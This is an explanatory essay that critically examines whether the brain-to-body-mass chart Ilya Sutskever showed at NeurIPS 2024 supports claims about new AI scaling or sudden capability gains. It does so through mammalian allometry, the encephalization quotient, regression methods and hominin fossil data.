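# Brain Scaling and Human Evolution as Evidence for Sudden Gains in AI Capability

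## The brain-size chart and the claims made from it

Across mammals, brain size increases with body size in a fairly regular way. Biologists use the word allometry for relations like this, in which one bodily measure changes with another. A human brain, however, is several times heavier than that of a typical mammal of the same weight, and fossils of our extinct relatives show that brains in the human lineage grew a great deal over the past few million years. Some AI researchers see this history as a guide to their own field. Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, consist of many simple connected units that loosely imitate neurons, and for much of the past decade developers have improved them by making them bigger. These researchers suggest that if a growing brain gave one lineage of apes language and technology, growing networks may give machines comparable new abilities.

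A prominent recent case is a talk Ilya Sutskever gave on 13 December 2024 in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, had left earlier that year to start Safe Superintelligence. He was speaking because *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, was one of two papers to win that year's prize for work that had stood up well after ten years (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). About ten minutes into his retrospective, he showed a chart of brain mass against body mass.

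### The chart

A page on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, carries near-verbatim captions of the talk. Many years earlier, Sutskever told the audience, he had watched another speaker at the same conference show a graph of body mass and brain mass in mammals. Biology is messy, that speaker had said, but here was a rare tight relationship. Sutskever went looking for the graph, and Google Images turned up a version with three groups on it. The mammals fell along a line. The non-human primates did "basically the same thing". The hominids, by which he meant close relatives of humans such as Neanderthals and *Homo habilis*, followed a line with a different, steeper slope. (AI researchers usually say "hominid", a word that today also covers the great apes. The precise term for species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees is hominin.)

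Sutskever concluded that the chart was "a precedent", an example of biology "figuring out some kind of different scaling". A second, partial transcript in the blog post *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* has the same wording. He added that AI researchers had so far scaled only the first thing they had worked out how to scale, and that they would without doubt work out what to do next. Then he moved on to superintelligence.

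He named no author or journal for the picture, and its original publication has not been found. This matters because the steep line depends on which fossils its maker included and on how they estimated the body weight of species known only from bones. Only the fossil record can settle whether hominins follow a different slope at all. Even the mammal line is less secure than the talk suggested. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The bigger the animal, the bigger its brain?* (2024), researchers who studied mammal brains describe a curve that levels off at large body sizes, rather than the straight line earlier work had assumed.

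### Power laws and slopes

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, as Sutskever pointed out. Each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by ten, so the marks for brain mass run 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 grams. A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, so on these axes a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent b.

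If the exponent is 0.75, a body ten times heavier has a brain 10^0.75, or about 5.6, times heavier, so the brain's share of body weight falls to a little over half of what it was. At an exponent of 1 the share stays constant, and above 1 it rises with body size. If hominins followed an exponent of 1.5 (a number chosen only for illustration), a body twice as heavy would have a brain 2.8 times heavier, compared with 1.7 times at 0.75.

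A group of species can have larger brains than the general pattern predicts in two ways, and the difference affects what the chart could mean for AI. If the constant a in the formula is higher, the whole line moves up, and every species in the group, small or large, has a brain that is larger than expected by the same factor, say two. If the exponent is higher, the line is steeper, and the advantage grows with body size. Sutskever spoke of a different scaling exponent, so he was making the second, stronger claim.

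### Why he showed it

Sutskever showed the chart soon after telling the audience that pre-training, the main method of the previous years, was coming to an end. Pre-training is the first stage in building a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and have the model predict each word from the words before it. At the start, the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random, so its predictions are useless. In a procedure called gradient descent, the training program measures the error, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle many times.

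Pre-training attracted so much money because its returns were predictable. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his November 2025 interview with Sutskever, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described this pattern as a power law between a model's loss and its data, compute or parameters. Loss is the size of the model's prediction error, and compute is the amount of calculation used in training. A measured relationship like this is called a scaling law. For compute C, the loss is L = a·C^(−b), ignoring the minimum error that no amount of training can remove. The negative exponent means that loss falls as compute rises.

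A larger exponent would reduce the compute needed to halve the loss. If b = 0.05, again for illustration, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. If b = 0.1, halving the loss takes only 2^10, or about a thousand, times the compute. A better constant a would also help, but it would reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

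Sutskever worried that the supply of text for training had stopped growing while computing power kept increasing. Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, reported for Reuters his explanation that "we have but one internet". In the talk Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI. He then listed what other people were trying: AI agents, synthetic data (training text that models write themselves), and inference-time compute, which means letting a model calculate for longer before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did. He showed the brain chart next. It gave the audience a reason to think that scaling could continue in another form after one kind ended. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* also interpreted the chart as a suggestion that AI might need new scaling approaches beyond pre-training.

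Brains changed through natural selection, without anyone "figuring out" anything. Inherited traits that helped their bearers leave more surviving offspring became more common over the generations. This process changed the brain's design, whereas gradient descent, as developers normally use it, only fits the parameters of a network design that researchers have already chosen. So if hominins are a precedent for anything in AI, the closest counterpart to the evolutionary change is probably a discovery by researchers, rather than something that happens by itself during a training run.

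### Three different claims

People who bring the human brain into arguments about AI draw at least three conclusions from it, and they often run them together.

The first claim is that more of the same scaling will carry AI past a threshold into qualitatively new abilities. On this view, a human brain is roughly an enlarged ape brain, with the same kinds of cells in much the same arrangement, and the enlargement was enough to make language and science possible. Supporters can cite comparisons between species. According to the blog post *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, the number of neurons in an animal's cerebral cortex predicts its intelligence better than brain size or brain size relative to body size. The post uses this to explain why crows and parrots are so clever, since their tiny brains hold a great many tiny neurons. If the number of units matters most, a developer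 who keeps adding units has reason to be optimistic.

The second claim is that a new kind of scaling exists, one that turns resources into ability better than the present kind, and that researchers can find it. If Sutskever's chart supports any claim, it supports this one. He had just told the audience that pre-training would end, so he was not using hominins to argue that bigger pre-training runs would be enough.

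The third claim is that powerful AI will arrive suddenly, with little warning from earlier trends. The usual biological argument for this starts from how quickly humans pulled ahead of other animals, and from the roles that selection and culture played. Sutskever said in the talk that superintelligence would be qualitatively different from present systems. But he added that he was not saying how or when, and he did not connect the speed of its arrival with the chart.

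Claims about sudden change often confuse phase changes with fast, smooth growth. In this debate, a phase change is a rapid, qualitative change in ability over a small change in scale. Ice stays solid as it warms from −10 °C to −1 °C, but melts when it warms two more degrees. A quantity that doubles every year, by contrast, grows smoothly. It soon becomes enormous, but it grows at the same rate each year, so anyone with the earlier figures can predict the next one.

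A bend in a line on a logarithmic chart is a change in slope, not a phase change. Where a line of slope 0.75 meets a line of slope 1.5, both give the same brain size. For an animal 10 percent heavier, the first line gives a brain about 7 percent heavier and the second a brain about 15 percent heavier. The lines separate steadily, without a jump. The chart also has no time axis, so it doesn't show whether the change took ten thousand years or several million. Even if the steep hominin line is real, the chart alone does not support the claim that the change was abrupt.

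### One brain, two opposite lessons

The human brain is cited as evidence both for thresholds and for a new kind of scaling, but these claims are in tension, and anyone who makes both needs to explain how they fit together. If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with more neurons, then human abilities came from continuing the same kind of scaling, and the brain is no precedent for a different kind. But if hominins reached those abilities only by leaving the line that other mammals follow, AI developers may never reach comparable abilities by staying on their current line.

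The chart relates body mass to brain mass, and neither axis measures intelligence. An AI scaling law relates a resource such as compute to a measure of performance. The biological equivalent would plot scores on some test of ability against brain mass or neuron count, and Sutskever did not show such a plot. A steep hominin line would show that hominins came to have more brain for a given body mass. This could be true even if each gram of brain did exactly what it does in other primates. In that case, hominins would have found a way to grow more brain tissue without using it differently, and the chart would be a step in the argument for thresholds, with the new abilities following from brain size.

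This is easy to miss because people so readily treat a large brain for one's body as a sign of intelligence. A chapter in the National Academy of Sciences volume *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) lists this inference among the "facts" (the quotation marks are the chapter's) that neuroscientists have become used to: the human brain is larger than expected for its body, and "therefore the most cognitively able".

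A more charitable reading of Sutskever's analogy treats the body as a constraint on brain growth. An animal has to feed its brain, carry it and give birth to it, and most mammals seem to get only so much brain for their size, but hominins got more. AI developers are limited by the supply of text, and a method that learned more from each page would loosen that limit much as hominins loosened theirs. The analogy holds reasonably well on this reading, but researchers cannot infer from one lineage's escape from a limit on brain size whether the limit on text data has a similar way out, or where to look for it.

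### The 2025 interview

Sutskever discussed evolution at length when he spoke to Patel in November 2025, but he did not bring up the chart again. By then he openly doubted plain scaling. He called the years from about 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that a new age of research had begun. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. This comes close to denying the claim about thresholds, at least for the methods of the time.

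He also said that the field had already moved once from one type of scaling to another, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its parameters according to the score for each attempt. By his account, then, AI already had its own precedent for a change of scaling, separate from the fossil evidence. But he was not fully committed to the word "scaling". He asked whether finding a wholly different way to train models would count as scaling or just as a better use of resources. The same question applies to the hominin chart, where "different scaling" could mean a change in almost anything.

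Of the biological evidence he discussed in the interview, he was most interested in how well people learn. In his view, models generalize far worse than humans: they need much more data and still make mistakes that a fifteen-year-old would not. He found it plausible that evolution explains the human advantage in vision, hearing and locomotion, since our ancestors depended on those skills for many millions of years and may have passed on a strong prior, meaning built-in expectations that reduce how much an individual has to learn. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that, yet people still learn them well. He inferred that humans must have a better general learning method, and that the existence of such people is "a proof that it can be done".

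This is a better argument for a new kind of scaling than the chart. It compares how much learners gain from a given amount of experience, which matters to a developer short of data, and it does not depend on the body weights of extinct species. Its weakness is that evolution may have shaped general abilities, such as handling symbols, planning or learning from a teacher, long before anyone used them for algebra. If so, part of what looks like a superior learning method is a prior that took a very long time to build.

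Patel also asked about self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with one another. It would be a natural candidate for a different kind of scaling, because it needs compute but no outside data. Sutskever said this had once drawn him to it, but that its traditional form was "too narrow", good mainly for skills such as negotiation and strategy. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. He said he had opinions about what the new recipe would be but could not discuss them.

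### How far the biology can be trusted

Sutskever's reasoning from biology is open to criticism beyond this one chart, mainly for an assumption in the older, prize-winning work. In 2014 he and his co-authors had argued that a neural network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. As he reconstructed it in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, the argument depends on artificial and biological neurons being similar, or at least not too different. Real neurons are slow, so a signal can pass through only a few steps in a tenth of a second. On this reasoning, an artificial network with about that many layers and the same connections should do the same job.

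The whole argument depends on artificial neurons being similar to living ones. An artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. A living neuron has branching inputs that interact, chemistry that changes over time, and connections that alter as it works, and nobody has shown that one artificial neuron can stand in for it. Sutskever conceded part of this in 2025, when he told Patel that human neurons might do more computing than people think and that this could make things more difficult. This also matters for the claim about thresholds, because a neuron count is little help in estimating how large a network must be if no one knows how many artificial neurons match one living neuron.

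Sutskever's use of single cases deserves similar caution. In the interview he recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and stayed articulate and good at puzzles, yet took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever took this as a hint that evolution had hardcoded emotions to guide decisions. He may be right, but one case retold from memory doesn't establish whether the man lost all emotion or only some, or whether the damage also affected parts of the brain with other functions.

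To his credit, he has not claimed much for the method. When asked at NeurIPS whether other structures in the brain were worth imitating, he replied that biological inspiration had so far meant little more than "let's use neurons", and that more detailed inspiration had been very hard to come by. The chart is best read with the same caution, as encouragement to look for something rather than a measurement of what is there.

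### What each claim would need

The threshold claim holds only if ability depends mainly on the size of a brain or network, with design playing a minor part, and changes in kind at certain sizes. The human case supports the claim only if human brains are close to enlarged versions of other primate brains, and if size explains human abilities more than culture does. The claim also has to explain why elephants, which have much larger brains than people, lack those abilities. Finally, the thresholds have to be reachable with the data and computing power that developers can get.

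A new kind of scaling could exist even if hominins turn out to lie on the same line as other primates, so it depends less on the fossils than Sutskever's talk implied. Hominins are a precedent for it only if their steeper slope is real and reflects a change in how brains turn resources into ability, which a plot of brain mass against body mass cannot establish. Engineers would also have to be able to build a counterpart to that change. Humans' ability to learn from little data shows that such learning is physically possible, but not that the method is simple enough to find soon or that it will keep producing gains as machines grow.

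The claim that gains will be abrupt needs evidence about time as well as scale. Smooth progress could feel sudden if developers increased scale very fast, and even a true phase change would unfold slowly if they approached it over a decade. So defenders of the claim have to show that the step from modest to transformative AI takes little calendar time, and that weaker systems do not fill the gap along the way. Sutskever told Patel that he expected several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time, and that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually.

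## Brain and body size across living mammals

The hominin line on Sutskever's chart stands out only because it is steeper than the line for other mammals, so the contrast depends heavily on how biologists draw the mammal line. They plot each species as one point on logarithmic axes, using its average brain and body mass, and fit a straight line to the points. The usual method, ordinary least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The line's slope is the exponent they report.

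Newer studies also use statistical methods that account for how closely species are related. Lions and tigers, for example, have similar brains and bodies partly because they inherited them from the same ancestor, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

Body mass closely predicts brain mass across mammals. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, assembled data on 1,504 species and found that body mass alone accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in brain mass on logarithmic axes. But because those axes cover animals from shrews to whales, a species can appear close to the fitted line even if its brain is twice or half the predicted mass.

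### Two-thirds or three-quarters

For decades biologists argued about the exponent, and most favoured either 2/3 or 3/4. The case for 2/3 comes from geometry. If an animal doubles in length, width and height, its weight increases eightfold but its skin area only fourfold, so area grows as the 2/3 power of mass. If the brain's work depends mainly on the body's surfaces, for example on touch signals from the skin, brain mass should follow the same rule. Sapiens compares a dachshund with a squirrel. The dachshund weighs about 27 times as much and has a brain about 9 times as big, which matches the 2/3 rule because 27^(2/3) is 9.

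The argument for an exponent of 3/4 is based on energy use. An animal's resting energy use rises roughly as the 3/4 power of its body mass, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. If every species devotes the same share of its energy to its brain, brain mass should also rise as the 3/4 power of body mass.

The small difference between the two exponents has a large effect on predicted brain size when body sizes vary widely. A 5,000 kg elephant weighs 250,000 times as much as a 20 g mouse. Its brain should be about 4,000 times heavier than the mouse's if the exponent is 2/3, and about 11,000 times heavier if it is 3/4.

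It is less obvious why a bigger body should need a bigger brain. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* lists several reasons. A larger skin needs more neurons to keep touch equally sharp. Signals also travel further, which requires thicker and better insulated nerve fibres, and the brain must predict more to compensate for the delays. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, accepts that bodily demands play a part, but warns that a correlation does not show that body size controls brain size. Total brain size is the sum of the sizes of the brain's parts, and selection can enlarge some parts and not others.

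### The encephalization quotient

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harry Jerison turned the mammal line into a score, the encephalization quotient or EQ. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* sets out the reasoning behind it: a body of a given size needs a certain amount of brain to run it, and any brain beyond that amount could serve other cognitive functions. So Jerison divided an animal's actual brain mass E by the brain mass expected for its body mass M. With both in grams,

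EQ = E / (0.12·M^(2/3)).

For a 65 kg person with a 1,350 g brain, the 2/3 power of 65,000 is about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 194 g. The EQ is 1,350 / 194, or about 7. For a 45 kg chimpanzee with a 400 g brain, the expected brain mass is 152 g and the EQ is about 2.6. If the chimpanzee weighs 55 kg and has the same brain mass, its EQ drops to 2.3. Published EQs for a species vary partly because they are calculated from different body weights.

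An EQ of 7 means that a human brain is seven times as heavy as the formula predicts for a mammal of that weight, not that humans are seven times as intelligent as the average mammal. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, researchers came to regard EQ as the best stand-in for cognitive ability because it ranks humans first by a wide margin, which brain mass alone does not. This is a weak reason to trust EQ, because the researchers knew in advance which species they wanted to rank first.

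Lower down, the ranking makes less sense. African elephants have an EQ of about 1.3, similar to that of a walrus, a camel or a squirrel. A capuchin, a small South American monkey, scores 2.8 if it weighs 3 kg and has a 70 g brain, which puts it ahead of the chimpanzee. A 120 kg gorilla with a 480 g brain scores only 1.6. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchins and gorillas rank the other way round in cognitive ability. (Absolute brain size has its own exceptions, which the evidence from neuron counts and animal tests helps to explain.)

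Whether the capuchin or the gorilla ranks higher depends on the exponent. With the weights above, they tie at about 0.52, and the capuchin ranks higher only if the exponent is larger than that. The 2/3 in Jerison's formula may be too high for comparing abilities. In primate species whose males are much bigger than the females, brain weight increases from the average female to the average male with an exponent of only about 0.27. If the sexes are about equally clever, an animal ten times heavier needs less than twice the brain to be just as clever, compared with 4.6 times under Jerison's formula. With an exponent of 0.27, the gorilla scores about two and a half times as high as the capuchin. However, males of these species weigh at most two or three times as much as females, while the gorilla weighs about forty times as much as the capuchin, so the exponent may not apply over that range. Humans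 score far higher than both animals with either exponent.

EQ also changes when only the body changes. Minervini, Accogli and colleagues (2016), in *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*, calculated an EQ of 0.38 for adult pigs raised for meat. The figure for newborn piglets is about 2.4, close to that of a chimpanzee. EQ falls as a pig grows up because its body grows much faster than its brain, not because it becomes less intelligent. The quotients of wild species may similarly reflect recent changes in body size, as *Why big brains?* points out.

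A wrong estimate of body mass can also distort the EQ of an extinct species. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, traced a supposed pattern in the relative brain size of early whales to inconsistent methods of estimating body mass.

### One line through several groups

Willemet describes two flaws in the EQ as "independently fatal". The first is that the formula needs a single exponent for all mammals, while he argues that each major group has its own. The second is that the proportions of brain parts differ between groups. He compared simians (monkeys and apes) with carnivores that had the same size medulla, the part of the brainstem that controls breathing and heartbeat. On average, the simians had about twice as much neocortex, the outer layer that does much of a mammal's complex processing.

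Biologists call a group of species a grade if its line has about the same slope as other groups' lines but sits higher or lower. A single line drawn through several grades can have a different slope from every grade's own line. This is a case of the Yule-Simpson effect, in which a pattern that holds within each group weakens, disappears or reverses in the pooled data.

A line drawn through several groups of mammals can have a different slope from the one within each group. Suppose that brain mass scales with body mass to the power of 0.6 in each of two groups, and that species in the second group are typically a hundred times heavier. If the second group's brains are also four times as heavy at a given body mass, a line through the centres of the two groups on a log-log plot has a slope of 0.9. If they are a quarter as heavy, the slope is 0.3.

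Pooling grades does not always lower the slope, as the example shows, although Dunbar (2026) writes in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* that it inevitably does. Willemet found a real case in which pooling raised the slope. When he fitted one line to insectivores and simians together, the smallest-brained insectivores were above it and the largest-brained simians below it, which happens when the common line is steeper than the groups' own lines. Insectivores are mostly small animals on a low grade, and simians are mostly larger animals on a high one. A steep line through hominins could have the same origin if the smaller, earlier species belonged to a lower grade than the larger, later ones.

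The fitted slope also depends on the regression method. Ordinary least squares treats every body mass as exact and attributes all the scatter to brain size. According to Dunbar, body size varies by up to 50 percent between populations of the same species, and errors of this kind make the fitted slope too shallow. He recommends reduced major axis regression, which allows for scatter in both variables. Its slope equals the least-squares slope divided by the correlation coefficient r. If r² is 0.89, a least-squares slope of 0.70 becomes 0.74, a change about half as large as the difference between 2/3 and 3/4. If r² is only 0.5, as it might be in a small group of similar species, a slope of 0.50 becomes 0.71.

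Reduced major axis regression can err in the other direction, though, by making the line too steep. Some species really do have larger brains than others of the same body mass, and the method treats part of that difference as error in body mass.

### A curve instead of a line

Venditti and colleagues questioned the straight line itself. They added one term to the usual equation:

log y = log a + b·log x + c·(log x)².

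If c is zero, the line is straight. The estimate of c is about −0.019, so the line bends downwards as bodies get bigger. With logarithms to base 10, the local slope falls by about 0.04 each time body mass increases tenfold. This adds up over the whole range of body sizes, so that for a given proportional change in body mass, brain mass changes about 44 percent less in the largest mammals than in the smallest. At human body weight the slope is roughly 0.5, well below either of the classic exponents.

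The researchers compared this single curve with a model that gave each order (a large group such as rodents, carnivores or primates) its own straight line. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another, and counted anything above 2 as support. The Bayes factor in favour of the single curve was about 156, even though the curve was the simpler model. Slopes differed between orders because orders of larger animals lay further along the curve, where it is shallower.

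If the relationship between brain and body size is curved on logarithmic axes, the dispute over whether its slope is 2/3 or 3/4 had no answer, because the slope depends on which animals a researcher includes. The curve would also explain why large animals tend to have low EQs. A straight line predicts brains that are too large for them, so a normal brain looks small.

The cause of the bend is unknown. The bend remained when Venditti and colleagues accounted for resting metabolic rate in 572 species, which counts against the idea that big animals can't get enough energy for proportionally larger brains. It also remained when they accounted for how efficiently brains are wired in 104 species. A similar bend appears across 1,182 bird species, so the explanation can't be specific to mammal brains.

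In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (2025), the same three researchers, Baker, Barton and Venditti, extended the work to 4,679 species, including fish, reptiles and insects, and reported that one curve fits nearly all of them. For a sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve predicts about 7 kg. The actual figure is about 7.8 kg. They also compared individuals within 376 vertebrate species, with at least ten measured in each. In larger species, brain size depends less on an individual's body size, and when they included this in their model, the curvature across species disappeared. This accounts for the curvature, but biologists don't yet know why individuals of large species vary in this way.

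### When the body changes instead of the brain

In *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) described a very different pattern from the one in the 2024 study. They used a computer model to search the family tree of 1,311 living and 107 extinct species for places where the brain-body relation changed. They found 30 grades, a term they use more broadly for any group whose line differs in height or slope. The earliest mammals had a slope of 0.51, and 16 of the 29 later shifts changed the slope.

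Their results include the best support in this literature for Sutskever's picture. Great apes, along with seals and their relatives, had the lowest slope in the sample, at 0.23, and hominins had the highest, at 1.10. But the hominin slope is estimated from 11 species, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.74, about the same as the classic 3/4, to 1.46.

A slope also depends on how much brain size varies in a group compared with body size, so it can be steep for a reason that has little to do with scaling. The variance in brain size was more than six times as large in hominins as in great apes, while the variance in body size was only about one and a half times as large. Hominin brains grew a great deal while bodies stayed fairly similar. If brains doubled over some period while bodies became 10 percent heavier, a line from the start to the end would have a slope above 7. That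 would not mean that a hominin twice as heavy would have a brain more than a hundred times the size. The slope would only show that brains and bodies both changed over the same period, and the hominin exponent on the chart may have arisen in the same way.

By contrast, Smaers and colleagues attribute the shallow lines of seals, great apes and baboons mainly to selection on body size. Seals and sea lions evolved a wide range of body sizes after they took to the water, while their brains varied much less. Comparing them with a single line for all mammals would wrongly suggest that selection gave them small brains, when most of the change was in their bodies.

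This also affects how unusual the human brain looks. Gorillas and orangutans weigh at least as much as people but have brains about a third the size, so many researchers concluded that the human brain is three times as big as expected for a primate of human weight. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, suggested that the great apes may instead have evolved unusually large bodies. Smaers and colleagues agree that changes in body size drove the shift in relative brain size in the great ape line, but they find that changes in brain size drove it in the hominin line.

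Venditti and colleagues think their curve makes most of these separate lines unnecessary. This is plausible for great apes and seals, which are large, because the curve is shallower at large sizes. It is not plausible for hominins, which are also large but have a steep line. The 2024 comparison treated primates as one order and did not test a separate line for hominins, so it doesn't settle the question. Venditti and colleagues did find that relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the mammalian background rate on the branch leading to humans. But they describe this as fast evolution away from a common curve, which doesn't require a new exponent.

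### What the axes could stand for in AI

Using the chart as a precedent for AI requires deciding what brain mass and body mass stand for. The obvious choice for brain mass is model size or training compute, since these are also quantities of machinery. Body mass then stands for whatever supports that machinery, such as a developer's total budget. On this mapping, a steeper line means that bigger developers devote proportionally more to the model, but the slope doesn't measure what each unit of compute achieves. With an exponent of 1.10, a developer with twice the budget would spend 2.14 times as much on compute, and compute's share of the budget would rise by about 7 percent.

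The table sets out this mapping and three others.

| Brain mass stands for | Body mass stands for | A steeper line would mean | Which claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size or compute | The developer's total resources | A larger share of resources goes into the model | More of the same scaling crosses thresholds, but only with separate evidence that size produces new abilities |
| Model size or compute | The supply of training text | Models can outgrow the limit that text places on them | A new kind of scaling exists, but only if the larger models also perform better |
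| Capacity of the model | Routine work the model must do | More capacity is left over for other tasks | More of the same scaling crosses thresholds, if spare capacity produces new abilities |
| Ability | Compute | Each increase in compute brings a larger gain in ability | A new kind of scaling exists |

Only the last mapping gives Sutskever's conclusion directly, but the biology supports it least because it treats brain mass as a measure of ability. Smaers and colleagues compare polar bears and California sea lions, which have similar body masses. The bear's brain is twice as heavy, but relative to the regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions, the sea lion has 3.6 times as much volume in regions associated with higher cognition. Brain mass can't show which animal is cleverer, and cognitive tests on polar bears are too scarce to tell.

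The mapping to spare capacity restates Jerison's idea and has the same problem as the EQ. An animal can have more brain left over because its brain grew or because its body shrank. Likewise, a developer could free capacity in a model by giving it fewer routine tasks, without finding a new way to scale.

No row supports the claim that powerful AI will arrive abruptly, because none of the mappings adds time to the chart. When Venditti and colleagues added time, they found a trend towards larger relative brain size in only three orders: rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. The primate trend had been running for more than 55 million years, with brains growing along more than 80 percent of the branches and bodies along fewer than 65 percent. The human branch then changed much faster, but in a direction primates had been following long before hominins existed.

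The chart is stronger evidence against the view that a long-standing regularity can't be broken. Brain size rises with body size across nearly the whole animal kingdom, yet hominins evolved brains far larger than their body weight would predict. One exception is enough to show that such a regularity can break, so an AI researcher who assumes that today's scaling laws must hold for every future method is making a similar mistake. Biologists also treated the relationship between brain and body size as a straight line for about a century before they had the data to show that it curves.

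This is a weaker reason for optimism than it seems, though. If Smaers and colleagues are right, the slope of the line relating brain size to body size changed 16 times in mammals, and some of the largest changes made it shallower, as in bears, seals and great apes. Most of the groups that moved to a new line were animals such as bats, baboons and sea lions, and none of them developed anything like human technology. If Venditti and colleagues are right instead, most of those changes don't reflect separate scaling rules, and mammals share a single curve along which brain size increases less as bodies get larger.

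## Brain growth in the human fossil record

Brains rot, so researchers estimate the size of an extinct hominin's brain from the space inside its skull. This endocranial volume is typically 5 to 10 percent larger than the brain, according to Dunbar. Body weight is harder to estimate. Researchers usually calculate it from the thickness of the leg bones, using formulas that work for living animals. The leg bones often come from a different individual than the skull. Each hominin point on Sutskever's chart therefore combines a fairly good estimate of brain size with a rough estimate of body weight.

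The idea that these points follow their own line long predates the AI debate. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026), a study from Western Washington University, credits an early version to David Pilbeam and Stephen Jay Gould in 1974.

### How steep is the hominin line?

In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019), Ian Miller, Robert Barton and Charles Nunn listed average figures for nine hominins. The table shows endocranial volume, female body mass, the volume they would expect in an ordinary primate of that mass, and how far the actual volume exceeds it. *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species that the skeleton Lucy belongs to, lived more than three million years ago. The two *Paranthropus* species belonged to a heavy-jawed side branch that died out.

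| Species | Endocranial volume (mL) | Female body mass (kg) | Expected volume (mL) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 458 | 30 | 289 | 59% |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 464 | 30 | 295 | 57% |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 481 | 34 | 319 | 51% |
| *Paranthropus robustus* | 563 | 32 | 308 | 83% |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 32 | 307 | 98% |
| *Homo rudolfensis* | 726 | 51 | 410 | 77% |
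| *Homo erectus* | 969 | 57 | 438 | 121% |
| Neanderthals | 1,426 | 65 | 474 | 201% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1,478 | 57 | 438 | 238% |

From *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo sapiens*, the braincase became 3.23 times larger and the body 1.9 times heavier, which gives a scaling exponent of log 3.23 divided by log 1.9, or about 1.8. An ordinary least-squares line through all nine hominins has a slope of 1.33. Its 95 percent confidence interval, about 0.85 to 1.82, is too narrow because the calculation treats the species as unrelated. Without Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, the slope drops to 0.95.

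Other pairs of species give very different exponents. The exponent from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus* is 0.80, which is unremarkable for a primate. The body became 78 percent heavier and the braincase 59 percent larger. The exponent from *Homo erectus* to Neanderthals is 2.9. The exponent from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* is undefined because both weigh 57 kg in the table, so the formula would require dividing by the logarithm of 1, which is zero.

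The choice of body weights matters just as much. The Western Washington researchers averaged estimates from many publications without separating the sexes and got 44 kg for *Australopithecus afarensis* and 65 kg for fossil *Homo sapiens*. With these figures, the exponent between the same two species rises from 1.8 to 2.9.

Slopes fitted to larger sets of species also disagree. The Western Washington researchers found a slope of 1.19 across 16 hominins and 1.27 across the seven members of the genus *Homo*, compared with 0.8 for living primates. But Seymour, Bosiocic and Snelling (2016), in *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster*, had found a slope of only 0.76, plus or minus 0.33, across 12 hominin species, close to the 0.71 they give for monkeys, apes and tarsiers. In their data, the hominin line is not unusually steep, and only *Homo sapiens* lies far above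 it.

The slope of 1.27 is also uncertain. The published test statistic implies a rough 95 percent interval of 0.70 to 1.84, which includes the primate slope of 0.8. The researchers found a significant difference between the two lines, but their test estimated scatter mostly from the 224 living species and did not account for shared ancestry.

Even a precise slope would not make these points a scaling law, because body mass does not predict brain size here. *Homo sapiens* has a braincase 53 percent larger than that of *Homo erectus* at the same listed mass. *Homo habilis* was barely heavier than *Australopithecus afarensis* but had a braincase a third larger. The excess in the last column of the table depends mostly on how recently a species lived. It would be roughly the same for every species if hominins had only moved to a higher grade, and it would depend on body mass if they had moved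 to a steeper line.

Some of the nine species probably descended from others in the table, or from their close relatives, so the nine are not independent tests. *Homo sapiens*, for example, probably inherited most of its large brain from ancestors already in the table. If the brain grew only once, over one long period, adding more species would describe that growth better but would not show that it would happen again. AI researchers who measure a scaling law can get much stronger evidence, because they can train separate models of several sizes by the same method.

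### What a primate of human size should have

Miller and colleagues avoided some of these problems by estimating how large a hominin's brain would be if it had followed the pattern of other primates. They fitted brain size to body mass in living primates, leaving out every hominin. Their method uses the family tree to give a species' close relatives more weight in its prediction than distant ones. It produces a distribution of predictions for each species, and they called a species an outlier if its actual brain size was more extreme than 97.5 percent of them.

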